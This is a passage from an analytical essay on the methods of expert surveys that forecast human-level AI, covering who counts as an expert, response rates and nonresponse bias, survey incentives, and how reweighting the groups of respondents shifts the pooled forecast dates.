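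Choosing experts by authorship includes more people than choosing only eminent researchers. A doctoral student who ran some of the experiments for one paper counts as much as the professor who has led the laboratory for thirty years. Reviewers accept papers for progress on a particular problem, so an author need not have thought about HLMI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose the highest answer, that the subject was a particular interest of theirs. The question was about impacts rather than dates, but the result suggests that this group is very different from the people who travelled to Oxford in 2011.

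Some would count that as an advantage, since people who have never taken a side on HLMI have no position to defend. But it doesn't make authors neutral about AI in general, because people choose to work in machine learning partly because they expect it to succeed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, as a limitation of expert surveys, that they may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

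Grace and colleagues describe the authors they surveyed as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. These authors do know well how fast their own areas have moved. The survey made some use of this by asking how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they entered it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. Answers to the direct questions gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL.

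Unlike the other two figures, the 19-year figure is based on experience, but it is an answer to a different question. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive until they can do those in the slowest area, and we can't infer much about the slowest area from the median one. An author who works on translation has no special knowledge of how soon a machine will be able to wire a house, which was one of the tasks in the 2023 survey.

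The list also leaves out several groups who might know something relevant. The most obvious are researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, which publish less and less at the six venues. None of those venues specialises in language, so the list also omits researchers who publish only at computational-linguistics conferences, even though language models have produced much of the recent progress. Grace and colleagues mention a separate 2022 survey that asked authors at those conferences about catastrophic risk.

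Economists and hardware specialists are missing because they work in other fields and mostly publish elsewhere. Yet the definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task "more cheaply" than human workers, and a machine's cost depends on the price of chips and electricity as well as on the algorithm. A machine-learning author asked for a date has to guess at all of these.

Adding the missing groups could move the date either way. Portfolio cites a series of expert forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median member expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. If those companies' researchers agree with their bosses, including more of them would make the date earlier. Including more economists might make it later. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, writes that economists have largely been sceptical of claims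 about AI's effect on employment, though this is beginning to change. But an economist can doubt that companies will replace workers soon and still believe that machines will be able to do the work, and the HLMI question is only about capability.

### Presenting at a conference

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, used conference programmes to find the "AI experts" for a study it published in 2025. This rule is stricter than counting everyone who attended, because conference organisers choose who appears on the programme. It is looser in one respect than requiring authorship, because programmes include invited speakers and panellists who may never have written a research paper.

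Surveying conference speakers could bring in people whom surveys of paper authors miss, such as a company's head of engineering or a lawyer who works on AI regulation. It excludes researchers whose employers don't let them speak in public, and co-authors whose colleagues presented their joint work. Treating speakers as experts on the future also assumes that the people who choose them can recognise knowledge about the future and are looking for it. They may just as well be looking for famous names or a good talk.

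How well the rule works depends on which conferences the pollster includes. Applied to the early polls, it would have cut the 2006 Dartmouth audience to about 40 people and removed the students and young postdocs. But it would have kept the organisers' circle, since Müller was on the programme at Dartmouth and Bostrom was on the programme at Oxford in 2011. Speakers at a meeting about building general AI are likely to be at least as committed to the idea as the audience.

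Pew's study can't show how much its rule for choosing experts would change the forecast date for human-level AI. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked its 1,013 experts how positive they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society and who should be responsible for governing it. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts were people who appear on AI conference programmes, and many of them have careers that depend on AI going well.

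### Wider and narrower lists

O'Donovan and Gurakan's group at University College London used a much longer list for its survey. The group collected the names of people who had written papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. It invited a random 99,516 of the 165,226 people on the list in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses.

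People can get on a list of arXiv authors without passing peer review, and the categories include scientists who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. Three-quarters of the respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 32 said it didn't involve AI at all. The team chose arXiv partly because company researchers use it, but 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23% included people in government as well as industry, so a list of preprint authors doesn't solve the problem of missing company researchers.

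AI Impacts criticised an earlier report of this survey because the survey team had chosen the population itself and hadn't done so transparently. The 2026 paper addresses much of the complaint about transparency by giving the categories, the dates and the number of authors. The complaint that the team chose its own population applies to every survey in which somebody picks the venues, including AI Impacts' own.

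The larger disagreement is about whether to ask researchers for dates at all. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 author survey treated its respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, questions that demand a probability hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They instead asked researchers to say in their own words what worried them. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, but replies that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because any decision to hurry or regulate a technology depends on a guess. It argues that the estimates of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated assumptions of whoever is making the decision. This is a good reason to collect the estimates, but not to trust machine-learning authors more than some other informed group.

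AAAI has also polled a broader group than its Fellows. A panel convened by the association's president published the views of 475 respondents in 2025, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A researcher can think that current methods will fail and still expect somebody to invent a better one soon, so this result is not a forecast that AGI is far away, though people sometimes take it as one.

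A small poll from October 2026 shows that some researchers combine these views. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while 52% said that it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 respondents must have said both that AGI was here or at most five years away and that it needed a breakthrough.

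The large gap between the Cybernews poll and the author surveys, whose pooled forecast reaches 50% only in 2042, is weak evidence that the two groups of authors think differently. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far easier than the author surveys' standard of doing every task better and more cheaply. It also asked almost two years later, and with 103 respondents, a few like-minded colleagues could noticeably shift the percentages.

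Other organisers have looked beyond AI research. Chivers reports on a 2026 survey that counted technology workers, economists and professional forecasters as experts on the economic effects of AI. A panel run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 272 members from 37 countries, including policy advisers and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Two of them worked for an Australian bank. The MIT panel estimated the risk of catastrophes such as cyberattacks and the concentration of power, and a bank employee may well know more than a machine-learning author about how a fraud would get through a bank's defences. But people chosen to assess harm may not be the right experts on when machines will be able to do every task.

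Philosophers are prominent in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts about AI systems that might have minds of their own. The 26 participants who agreed to be named include David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind. Leaving philosophers out of a survey on this subject would be odd, but this one still has the familiar problem of drawing on a small circle. Chalmers and another participant, Patrick Butlin, commented on the survey while its organisers were developing it, and the named participants also include Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2011 Oxford poll with Bostrom.

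### Philosophers, engineers and people who aim at general AI

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise* from *interactional expertise*, which helps address the complaint that the early polls asked the wrong people. A person with contributory expertise in a field can do its work, such as designing and training a neural network. A person with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it fluently with those who do. A journalist who has spent ten years among researchers might reach this level. Reading the papers isn't enough, because specialists share much of what they know only in conversation.

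Authorship and eminence both select people with contributory expertise in AI research, which critics of the early polls generally assume is the kind that matters. It is for many questions, such as whether a new training method works, which is best put to people who train models. But nobody has built HLMI, at least as the author surveys define it, so nobody has contributory expertise in building it. A forecast has to combine judgments about algorithms, chips, money and the work that people do in thousands of occupations. A person who can talk competently with specialists in all of these may be better placed to make one than someone who has mastered a single field.

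That gives some philosophers a better claim to be counted as experts than their critics allow. A philosopher who has worked alongside AI researchers for years may have interactional expertise, but merely reading about AI doesn't provide either kind. Philosophers are also skilled at noticing ambiguous questions, which is relevant to these surveys because "most human professions" and "every aspect" of intelligence were both ambiguous.

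The argument against counting philosophers as experts is that clarifying a question about AI doesn't help much with predicting when it will arrive. A philosopher may have an excellent argument about whether machines could think in principle, and still know nothing about whether progress will take twenty years or two hundred. Excluding the participants of the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI would hardly have changed the 2012–13 result, because their 50% year was close to that of the most-cited researchers.

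Engineers know how often a system that works in a demonstration fails in use, and how much it costs to make it reliable. That knowledge is relevant because HLMI has to be cheaper than human labour as well as better, but a list of paper authors includes only the engineers who publish. However, engineers usually plan for the next product rather than the next thirty years. Their experience of fixing today's faults may also make distant progress look harder than it is, if later systems don't have the same faults.

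Researchers who set out to build general AI are the most contested group. Supporters say that they have contributory expertise in the work closest to the actual problem, and that they have thought about how the parts fit together while others worked on one part. Critics answer that nobody has yet built general AI, so these researchers only have experience of trying, and that they chose this work because they already believed it would succeed within a reasonable time. The second objection also applies to people with interactional expertise, because someone who learns a field by talking to its members will also pick up their hopes.

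In 2012 this was an argument about how much weight one small conference in Oxford should have in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Building general AI has since become a common aim. Grace and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that want to create general human-level AI or something similarly transformative. Surveys of paper authors probably under-represent these companies' staff, so organisers now worry about missing the kind of researcher that critics once wanted to exclude.

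The case for including employees of AI companies is stronger than it was in 2012, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen and know how those systems were trained. The case against including them is also stronger, because many have salaries and shares that depend on the success of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues argue for scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a financial or political stake in it.

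O'Donovan and colleagues also cite evidence from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If that holds for AI, the main difference would be that company researchers' forecasts are more spread out than other authors', with an earlier 10% year and a later 90% year, while their 50% year might be much the same. An organiser could check this by comparing all three years between the two groups, but would first need a list with enough company researchers on it.

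## Who answers and who does not

Even if an organiser invites exactly the right people, the published date comes only from those who reply. How far it lies from the view of everyone invited depends on the response rate, $r$, and on how different the other people's views are:

$$\text{population mean}=r\times\text{respondents' mean}+(1-r)\times\text{non-respondents' mean}$$

In the 2023 author survey, the response rate $r$ was 0.15. Suppose the respondents' mean forecast was 2047, and the people who didn't reply would have averaged 2057. The mean for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 2047 + 0.85 × 2057 = 2055.5, which is 8.5 years later than the respondents' mean.

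The error is the gap between respondents and nonrespondents multiplied by the share who did not respond. With the same ten-year gap, it would be 9 years at the 10% response rate of the 2024 edition and 6.9 years at the 31% of the 2012–13 poll. AI Impacts points out that its 15% response rate is higher than the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues got, but that difference would reduce the error only from 9.6 years to 8.5. The size of the gap matters far more, since without a gap there is no error at any response rate.

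Surveys of authors average respondents' probability curves rather than their years, but the formula also works for those averages, one year at a time. Respondents in 2023 gave HLMI, on average, a 50% chance by 2047. The non-respondents' average for that year could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average for everyone invited could be between 7.5% and 92.5%. If every non-respondent thought HLMI impossible, the combined curve would never rise above 15%, so there would be no 50% year.

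Medians are no more reliable. When fewer than half of those invited reply, the answers alone put no limits on the median of the whole group, because everyone who did not reply might have said "next year" or "never". Of the four groups polled in 2012–13, only the AGI conference participants had a response rate above half, with 72 replies from 111 people. Even there, the median for all 111 could lie anywhere from the 17th to the 56th of the 72 answers, counted from the earliest.

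Nobody believes in these extremes, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the people who did not respond. Every reassurance that survey organisers offer is an argument for some such assumption.

Non-response is somewhat less of a problem for changes between surveys than for the dates themselves. If non-respondents had expected HLMI ten years later than respondents in both 2022 and 2023, both dates would be too early by a little over eight years, but the thirteen-year shift between them would be almost unaffected. This assumes that the gap between respondents and non-respondents stayed the same, but the release of ChatGPT and the constant news coverage of AI between the surveys may have changed who chose to answer.

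### From 21,800 names to 2,778 replies

Grace and colleagues give enough detail to follow the 2023 survey from the list of authors to the completed forms.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 |
| E-mail address found | 20,066 |
| Address worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The 15% response rate is the share of working addresses. As a share of all the names collected it is about 13%.

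Of the 15,681 people with working addresses who didn't respond, 15,189 (97%) never opened the survey, so very few had seen any of the questions. Some presumably decided against taking it, and others never noticed the e-mail.

Most people who started the survey kept answering questions. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions. The question skipped most often asked how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher, and 90% of those who saw it answered.

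AI Impacts uses a worst-case calculation to show that dropouts can't have affected its headline result on extinction risk, a median of 5%. It supposes that the 5% of respondents who left early were the least worried about extinction, and that the people who skipped the question were the least worried of those who remained. The true median would then be roughly the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. The calculation is sound, and it works because so few people are missing. The same calculation can't limit the possible effect of the 85% who never replied.

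AI Impacts also argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they guessed it would ask about extinction, others would probably have quit when they reached those questions, and hardly anyone did. This is some evidence, but someone who has already spent ten minutes on a form and expects $50 at the end has a reason to continue that someone who hasn't opened the e-mail lacks. The argument also doesn't work for the 2022 edition, in which only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished. The others may have left for reasons unrelated to risk, such as the length of the questionnaire.

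Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions before the form required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. They are about 3% of the non-respondents, so even if all of them left in protest, they would account for little of the non-response.

Grace and colleagues checked 17,793 sets of answers about dates and removed about 8% of them. They removed 555 because they gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible, 568 because they were incomplete, and the rest for less common reasons.

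The 2024 edition had a lower response rate, and according to the figures in Portfolio, nearly a quarter of its respondents had been invited by mistake. If mistaken invitations were equally common among non-respondents, the response rate among the intended researchers was still about 10%. If people invited by mistake were less likely to reply, the rate was higher. AI Impacts calls the 2024 edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is wrong if size means number of respondents, because its 2023 edition had more, with 2,778.

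### The invitation and the reward

In January 2024 a commenter called lilly objected to the 2023 survey in an online discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of its results. Lilly doubted the value of a survey with a 15% response rate, and suspected that many AI researchers didn't open it because they don't worry much about the risks of AI, and that they would have answered differently. Lilly credited the organisers with trying to reduce this bias, but rejected the defence that low response rates are normal in surveys of experts, because the subject was loaded.

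Grace and colleagues do offer that defence, citing Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect around 10%. The commenter has the stronger argument. Other surveys' response rates help us judge whether the organisers did their job competently, but those rates are not part of the formula.

AI Impacts' better reply is that most people couldn't have skipped the survey to avoid the questions on risk, since the invitation didn't mention risk. The invitation did include links to earlier surveys and some of the organisers' names and affiliations. Grace and colleagues accept that anyone who investigated, or who remembered an earlier edition, could work out that the survey would ask about risk, and that this was becoming more likely as the surveys became better known. AI Impacts answers that the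 linked pages don't mention extinction prominently either. The abstract of the 2016 paper, for example, covers only when machines will reach various milestones.

The vague invitation gives much less protection against self-selection on the date of HLMI than on risk, because the topic it announced, "the future of AI progress", fairly describes what people disagree about. A researcher who thinks forecasts of human-level AI are idle talk can decline on reading those words, much as Dreyfus declined in 2012, while a colleague who thinks about little else has a reason to accept.

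It is also less obvious whether including the researchers the commenter says are missing would make the predicted date earlier or later. Some people are unworried about AI because they think HLMI is centuries away, while others expect it soon and think it will go well.

The organisers tested whether payment raised the response rate before offering it to everyone. They offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a pilot group made up of 5% of the addresses (about 1,000), and put another 5% in an unpaid group. They invited both groups on 11 October 2023. The paid group responded at a "substantially higher" rate, which the paper doesn't quantify, and within days the organisers extended the offer to all participants, including the unpaid pilot group. The main invitations followed on 15 October, and the survey closed on 24 October. The survey took the median respondent an estimated 16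 minutes.

Grace and colleagues expected payment to attract people broadly, whatever their opinions. The $50 reward should help recruit people who find the subject dull, but it probably doesn't attract everyone equally, because $50 for 15 minutes is excellent pay for a doctoral student but of little interest to a senior researcher at a technology company. According to AI Impacts, participants could choose between a gift card, a prepaid card and a donation, depending on their country, and the invitation warned that in some countries only a donation would be possible.

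### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2023 survey, the organisers took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. They used public data to make their best guesses at each person's gender, region, year of starting a PhD, number of citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Four groups were under-represented among the respondents.

| Group | Reported ratio | Relative to | Implied response rate |
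|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% | Share among non-respondents | about 10% |
| Women | 66% | Share among non-respondents | about 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | Average response rate | about 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% | Average response rate | about 13% |

The last column is calculated from the overall rate of 15% to put the four ratios on the same scale. AI Impacts' FAQ treats the 66% for women as relative to the average too, which makes little difference. Women made up only around one in ten of each sample, so their ratio depends on a few dozen people, and chance could explain much of the shortfall.

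The low response rates among industry researchers and highly cited authors fit the guess that $50 means less to people with high salaries and full inboxes. Industry researchers are already underrepresented on the list, and they are even more underrepresented among respondents because those on the list reply about two-thirds as often as the average author.

An imbalance of this size has a modest effect on the date. If three in ten of the invited authors worked in industry and expected HLMI ten years earlier than everyone else, they would make up about two in ten respondents at the rates in the table, and the survey's mean would be about one year too late. The organisers also found no statistically significant association between most of these characteristics and answers about HLMI. Region was an exception. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI earlier, so AI Impacts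 infers that a sample without this bias would give a somewhat earlier date. Organisers can correct for known imbalances like these by weighting responses.

The comparison would have revealed a sample made up entirely of students, or one with no professors, but it can't show whether, within each group, the people who replied think like the people who didn't. A sample could have the right numbers of students, professors, women and company researchers and still consist mainly of the members of each group who find HLMI exciting. The organisers could look up a non-respondent's citations but not the year that person expects HLMI, and citations are a poor guide to that year, since they had no significant effect on the forecasts in the 2023 data.

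To check whether enthusiasts dominated the survey, the organisers asked respondents how much thought they had previously given to when HLMI would be developed. Only 7.6% said "a great deal". Even if all of them were certain that HLMI would exist by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year only from 50% to 46%. So the 2047 date can't be due mainly to people who had thought a great deal about the subject.

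That figure doesn't show how strongly interest affected who replied, because nobody knows what share of non-respondents were equally interested. If it was 2%, then about 40% of the most interested researchers replied, compared with 15% overall. Milder interest may matter more than intense interest, because more people have it. On the matching question about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer just below "a great deal" was for people who had thought enough to have their own views. They may be more willing than their colleagues to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI.

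AI Impacts' strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about social impacts gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a risk are unlikely to have joined a survey to publicise it, so it is very hard to argue that the 5% came from worried researchers responding in large numbers.

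The same defence doesn't automatically extend to dates. Many people seem to settle on 5% because it is a round number, so you can drop a good number of answers from either end without changing a median of 5%, but a date from averaged curves moves a little with every answer added or removed. The check also uses only people who replied, and an uninterested researcher who answers for $50 may differ from one who deletes the e-mail because he finds the whole question silly.

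### Organisers and funders

People are more likely to answer someone they know, and Müller and Bostrom link their four groups' response rates to this. Of the 199 people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom ran or hosted, 115 replied (58%), compared with 55 of about 350 others (16%). Conference participants made up 36% of the people invited but 68% of those who replied.

Acquaintance with the organisers probably doesn't fully explain who answered. The most-cited authors are senior people who get many requests, and the two conference groups had different response rates (65% for AGI, 49% for PT-AI) although both knew the organisers. The AGI group knew the organisers, had just met them and cared about the question, so it is unclear which of these produced its higher rate.

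In their letter to the most-cited authors, the organisers warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". They asked recipients to reply even, "or especially", if they thought the exercise misguided. The poll failed by the organisers' own standard, since more than two-thirds of those invited did not reply.

The author surveys go to thousands of strangers, so personal acquaintance can't have nearly the same effect, though reputation might. The 2023 invitation listed affiliations with Oxford, Bonn and AI Impacts, and the opening page of the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts has published, named Katja Grace as the person who would control participants' data. AI Impacts agrees that researchers whose job is to reduce existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part. Some of them know about the survey in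 advance, and a handful of people have written to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations. But AI Impacts says there are too few such researchers to matter much, and it treats the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in social impacts as a rough upper limit on their number. In the 2024 survey, four people mentioned Grace by first name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her.

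In 2022 Grace also tried invitations with different combinations of names: Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI. She sent some invitations with no logo. The combinations of logos she tried all got response rates between 8% and 9% before reminders. Rates varied more with the written affiliations, and were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute, but she saw no pattern beyond noise. She was trying to raise the response rate rather than run an experiment, and changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

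Even a careful version of this trial would not have shown whether the logos affected the forecasts, because it measured only response rates. If MIRI's logo persuaded 100 worried researchers to take part and put off 100 sceptics, the response rate would stay the same even though the sample had changed. To detect such an effect, one would have to compare the dates given by people who saw different logos.

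The large grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Both have supported a great deal of work on risks from advanced AI. Funders could affect who answers if recipients knew about them and objected, but recipients would have to look up that information before deciding whether to open the e-mail. In its FAQ, AI Impacts addresses a different objection, that the organisers might adjust the survey to get results their funders like, but does not say who made it.

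AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding goes to respondents. It argues that it would be odd to pay $100,000 to reduce nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to the funders to reintroduce it. The organisers also registered the 2023 survey and their planned analysis in advance and published the anonymised data, which leaves less room to adjust the results afterwards.

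This is a reasonable answer to a charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one to the worry that funders choose projects whose organisers already share their interests, which can happen without pressure or bad faith. If surveys that ask about extinction are easy to fund, there will be more of them, run by people who think the question is important. That affects which questions get asked, but whether it affects the forecast HLMI date depends on whether the people who don't reply hold different views.

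### Getting answers from people who declined

The direct way to find out what non-respondents think is to get some of them to answer. Müller and Bostrom managed this with three people out of 28. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that let people quickly say why they didn't want to take part. Twelve of the many thousands who didn't respond used it. Among other motives, two of the twelve gave reasons connected with their opinions. They expected such research to lead to campaigns to slow AI down and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems, and they wanted to avoid this.

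AI Impacts takes this to suggest that about 10% of non-respondents might not have responded because of their opinions, though it thinks even that is unlikely, and says the effect would be small. A simple calculation mostly supports the claim that the effect would be small. Ten percent of the 2023 non-respondents is 8.5% of everyone invited. If they expected HLMI 50 years later than the respondents did, and all other non-respondents agreed with the respondents, the mean forecast would move later by a little over four years.

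But twelve volunteers are too few to give a reliable percentage, and people who refuse on principle are only part of the problem. As AI Impacts notes, someone who says "I don't have time" might have found the time if the subject had worried them more. Across thousands of people, small differences in willingness to reply can bias the result. Suppose half the field expects HLMI soon and half expects it 30 years later, and that 18% of the first half reply but only 12% of the second. The overall response rate is 15%, and the survey's mean is three years too early even though nobody refused on principle.

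Reminders make it easy to check, at least partly, whether people who don't respond would give different dates from those who do. In 2022 they roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% to about 17%. People who reply only after several reminders are in some ways more like those who never reply, so if they gave later dates than people who replied at once, this would suggest that those who never reply would give later dates still.

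AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and measure the effect. Suppose it offered $500 to 500 randomly chosen authors and 45% of them replied. Two-thirds of those 225 people would be researchers who wouldn't have answered for $50. If the group gave much the same dates as the ordinary respondents, it would be far more plausible that the rest of the field agrees. The payments would total $112,500, about what AI Impacts says it spends on rewards for an entire survey.

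## How pooling weights the groups

When the organisers of a survey count every reply equally, they still weight the groups, because each group gets a weight equal to its share of the replies. That share depends on how many people the organisers invited from the group and how many of those answered. In the 2012–13 poll, participants in the AGI conferences in Oxford made up 20% of the people invited but sent 72 of the 170 replies, so they got 42% of the weight.

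The published means reveal these weights. If $n_g$ is the number of replies from group $g$ and $n$ is the total, then

$$\text{pooled mean}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\times\text{mean of group }g$$

The table gives each group's dates for a 50% chance of HLMI. Weighting the four group means by each group's share of the replies gives 2081, the mean Müller and Bostrom report for all respondents. An organiser who preferred other weights would only need to replace the fraction $n_g/n$.

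| Group | Share of people invited | Share of replies | Median 50% year | Mean 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (philosophy and theory conference) | 16% | 25% | 2048 | 2092 |
| AGI (general AI conferences) | 20% | 42% | 2040 | 2073 |
| EETN (Greek AI association) | 46% | 15% | 2050 | 2097 |
| TOP100 (most-cited authors) | 18% | 17% | 2050 | 2072 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2040 | 2081 |

These are the paper's own figures, and the results page on the PT-AI conference's website has the same ones. The AI Impacts summary has 2040 for the most-cited authors, probably because somebody copied the wrong row: all three of its dates for them match its dates for all respondents. (The summary credits its table to Bostrom's 2014 book, so the slip may have happened there.)

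### Why the pooled median is 2040

The pooled median is 2040, the same as the AGI group's median and eight to ten years earlier than the other three groups' medians. A pooled median always falls within the range of the group medians, but it is surprising to find it at the bottom. In each of the other groups, at most half of the answers were 2040 or earlier, but at least half of all the answers were, so the AGI group must have made up any shortfall. Many people probably chose 2040 itself because it is a round number.

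The medians of the other three groups lie between 2048 and 2050, so the pooled median would also fall in that range without the AGI group's 72 replies. That is eight to ten years later than the published date.

A small difference of opinion can cause a large jump in the median, because when people answer in round numbers, few of them pick years like 2043 or 2047. If the share who expect HLMI by 2040 falls from 51% to 49%, the median can jump most of the way to 2050, even though only one respondent in fifty has been replaced by somebody with a later date. The AGI group did expect HLMI earlier than the others, but the jump in the median exaggerates the group's effect on the pooled opinion.

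Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both, so some respondents had more than one vote. This is correct for the group medians, since an AGI participant who is also one of the most-cited authors belongs in both groups. But in the pooled figure, it gives that person twice the weight of someone in only one group. If there were five such people, they would have 10 of the 170 votes, or 6% of the weight instead of 3%. That would hardly change the result, but even "one person, one vote" doesn't quite describe how the published date was calculated.

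### Other weights for the same answers

Averaging the group medians gives a rough idea of what other weights would do. Weighting them by the number of people invited, for example, gives

$$\frac{88\times2048+111\times2040+250\times2050+100\times2050}{549}\approx2048$$

The next table compares this with three other rules. Its last column, the effective sample size, measures how much precision each rule leaves.

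| Rule | Weight of the AGI group | Average of group medians | Average of group means | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply counts equally | 42% | 2045 | 2081 | 170 |
| Every group counts equally | 25% | 2047 | 2084 | 145 |
| Groups count by number invited | 20% | 2048 | 2087 | 97 |
| Only EETN and TOP100 count | 0% | 2050 | 2084 | 55 |

The averages of medians only approximate the dates that a reweighted poll would have published. To find an exact date, an analyst would sort the individual answers from earliest to latest, weight each one, and add up the weights in that order until they reached half the total. Müller and Bostrom put the raw data on the poll's website so that others could do this kind of check.

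In the first row, the approximation gives 2045 for equal counting, five years later than the true pooled median of 2040. The 2048 in the third row should therefore be compared with 2045, so changing the weights accounts for between two and three years. Most of the eight-year gap between 2048 and the published 2040 comes from averaging medians instead of pooling answers. In the last row, both groups have a median of 2050, so their combined median is 2050 under any weights.

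The four groups' median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI all fall between 2040 and 2050, so any weighted mixture of the groups must also have its median in that range. Correcting the mix of respondents, which critics complain about, could therefore move this date by at most ten years, provided that the right mix is some combination of these four groups. This limit applies to the published medians, which leave out the seven people who answered "never". The paper's abstract gives the result as "2040-2050", the same range, but Müller and Bostrom don't explain why they report a decade rather than the median of 2040.

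Weights matter less for the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving, because the group medians run only from 2020 to 2024. They matter more for the 90% year, where the medians run from 2065 for the AGI group to 2093 for the Greek researchers. Weighting the groups by number invited instead of number of replies moves the average 90% year from 2074 to 2081.

### What post-stratification costs

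Weighting by the number invited is a simple case of post-stratification, in which organisers weight each group of respondents so that it counts in proportion to its size in the population of interest. If the population contains $N_g$ people from group $g$, and $n_g$ of them answered, each answer gets the weight

$$w_g=\frac{N_g}{n_g}$$

If the population is everyone invited in 2012–13, an answer from an AGI participant gets a weight of 111/72, or 1.5, and one from a PT-AI participant gets 2.0. An answer from one of the most-cited authors gets 3.4. An answer from a member of the Greek association gets 9.6, about six times the weight of an AGI participant's, because 26 respondents represent about 250 members.

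Uneven weights make the result less precise, since it depends heavily on a few people who might easily have answered differently. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of respondents when all the weights are equal. With the weights above, the sum of the weights is 549 and the sum of their squares is about 3,100, so the effective sample size is 549²/3,100, or about 97. That is more than 40% below the actual 170 respondents, and it makes the margin of error about a third wider. The 26 Greek respondents cause most of the loss, because they contribute more than three-quarters of the sum of squares. Giving the four groups equal weight reduces the effective sample size only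 to 145.

Even 97 is too high for this poll, because the formula assumes that opinions vary about equally within every group. The Greek answers were the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 200 years. If the respondents were a random sample of each group, chance would typically put the pooled mean off by about 12 years with equal weights and about 19 years with weights by number invited. With equal weights, the error would reach 19 years only if the number of answers fell from 170 to about 66. Reweighting moves the mean from 2081 to 2087, a change much smaller than the uncertainty it adds.

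The respondents were also not a random sample. Post-stratification can't remove nonresponse bias within a group, so the 26 Greek members who replied still have to represent the 224 who didn't. Counting every response equally gives the most weight to the group most willing to answer, while weighting by invitations gives nearly half the weight to the group with the lowest response rate. It's hard to say which is worse without knowing the views of the Greek members who didn't reply.

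Pollsters accept this loss of precision when they know exactly what they are correcting for. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for the public half of *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It included extra Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults to get more precise estimates for those groups, then weighted those groups' answers down to match their share of the population. It also trimmed the most extreme weights, at about the 1st and 99th percentiles, to limit the loss of precision.

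Pew Research Center gives a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for these adults. Between 3,500 and 4,000 equally weighted answers would give the same margin, so the adjustments seem to have reduced the effective sample size by roughly 30%. That loss matters less with Pew's more than 5,000 respondents than it would in a poll of 170 people. Trimming the largest weights wouldn't help the smaller poll much, because the largest weight belongs to the whole Greek group, and trimming it would mostly undo the correction.

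### Reweighting the 2023 author survey

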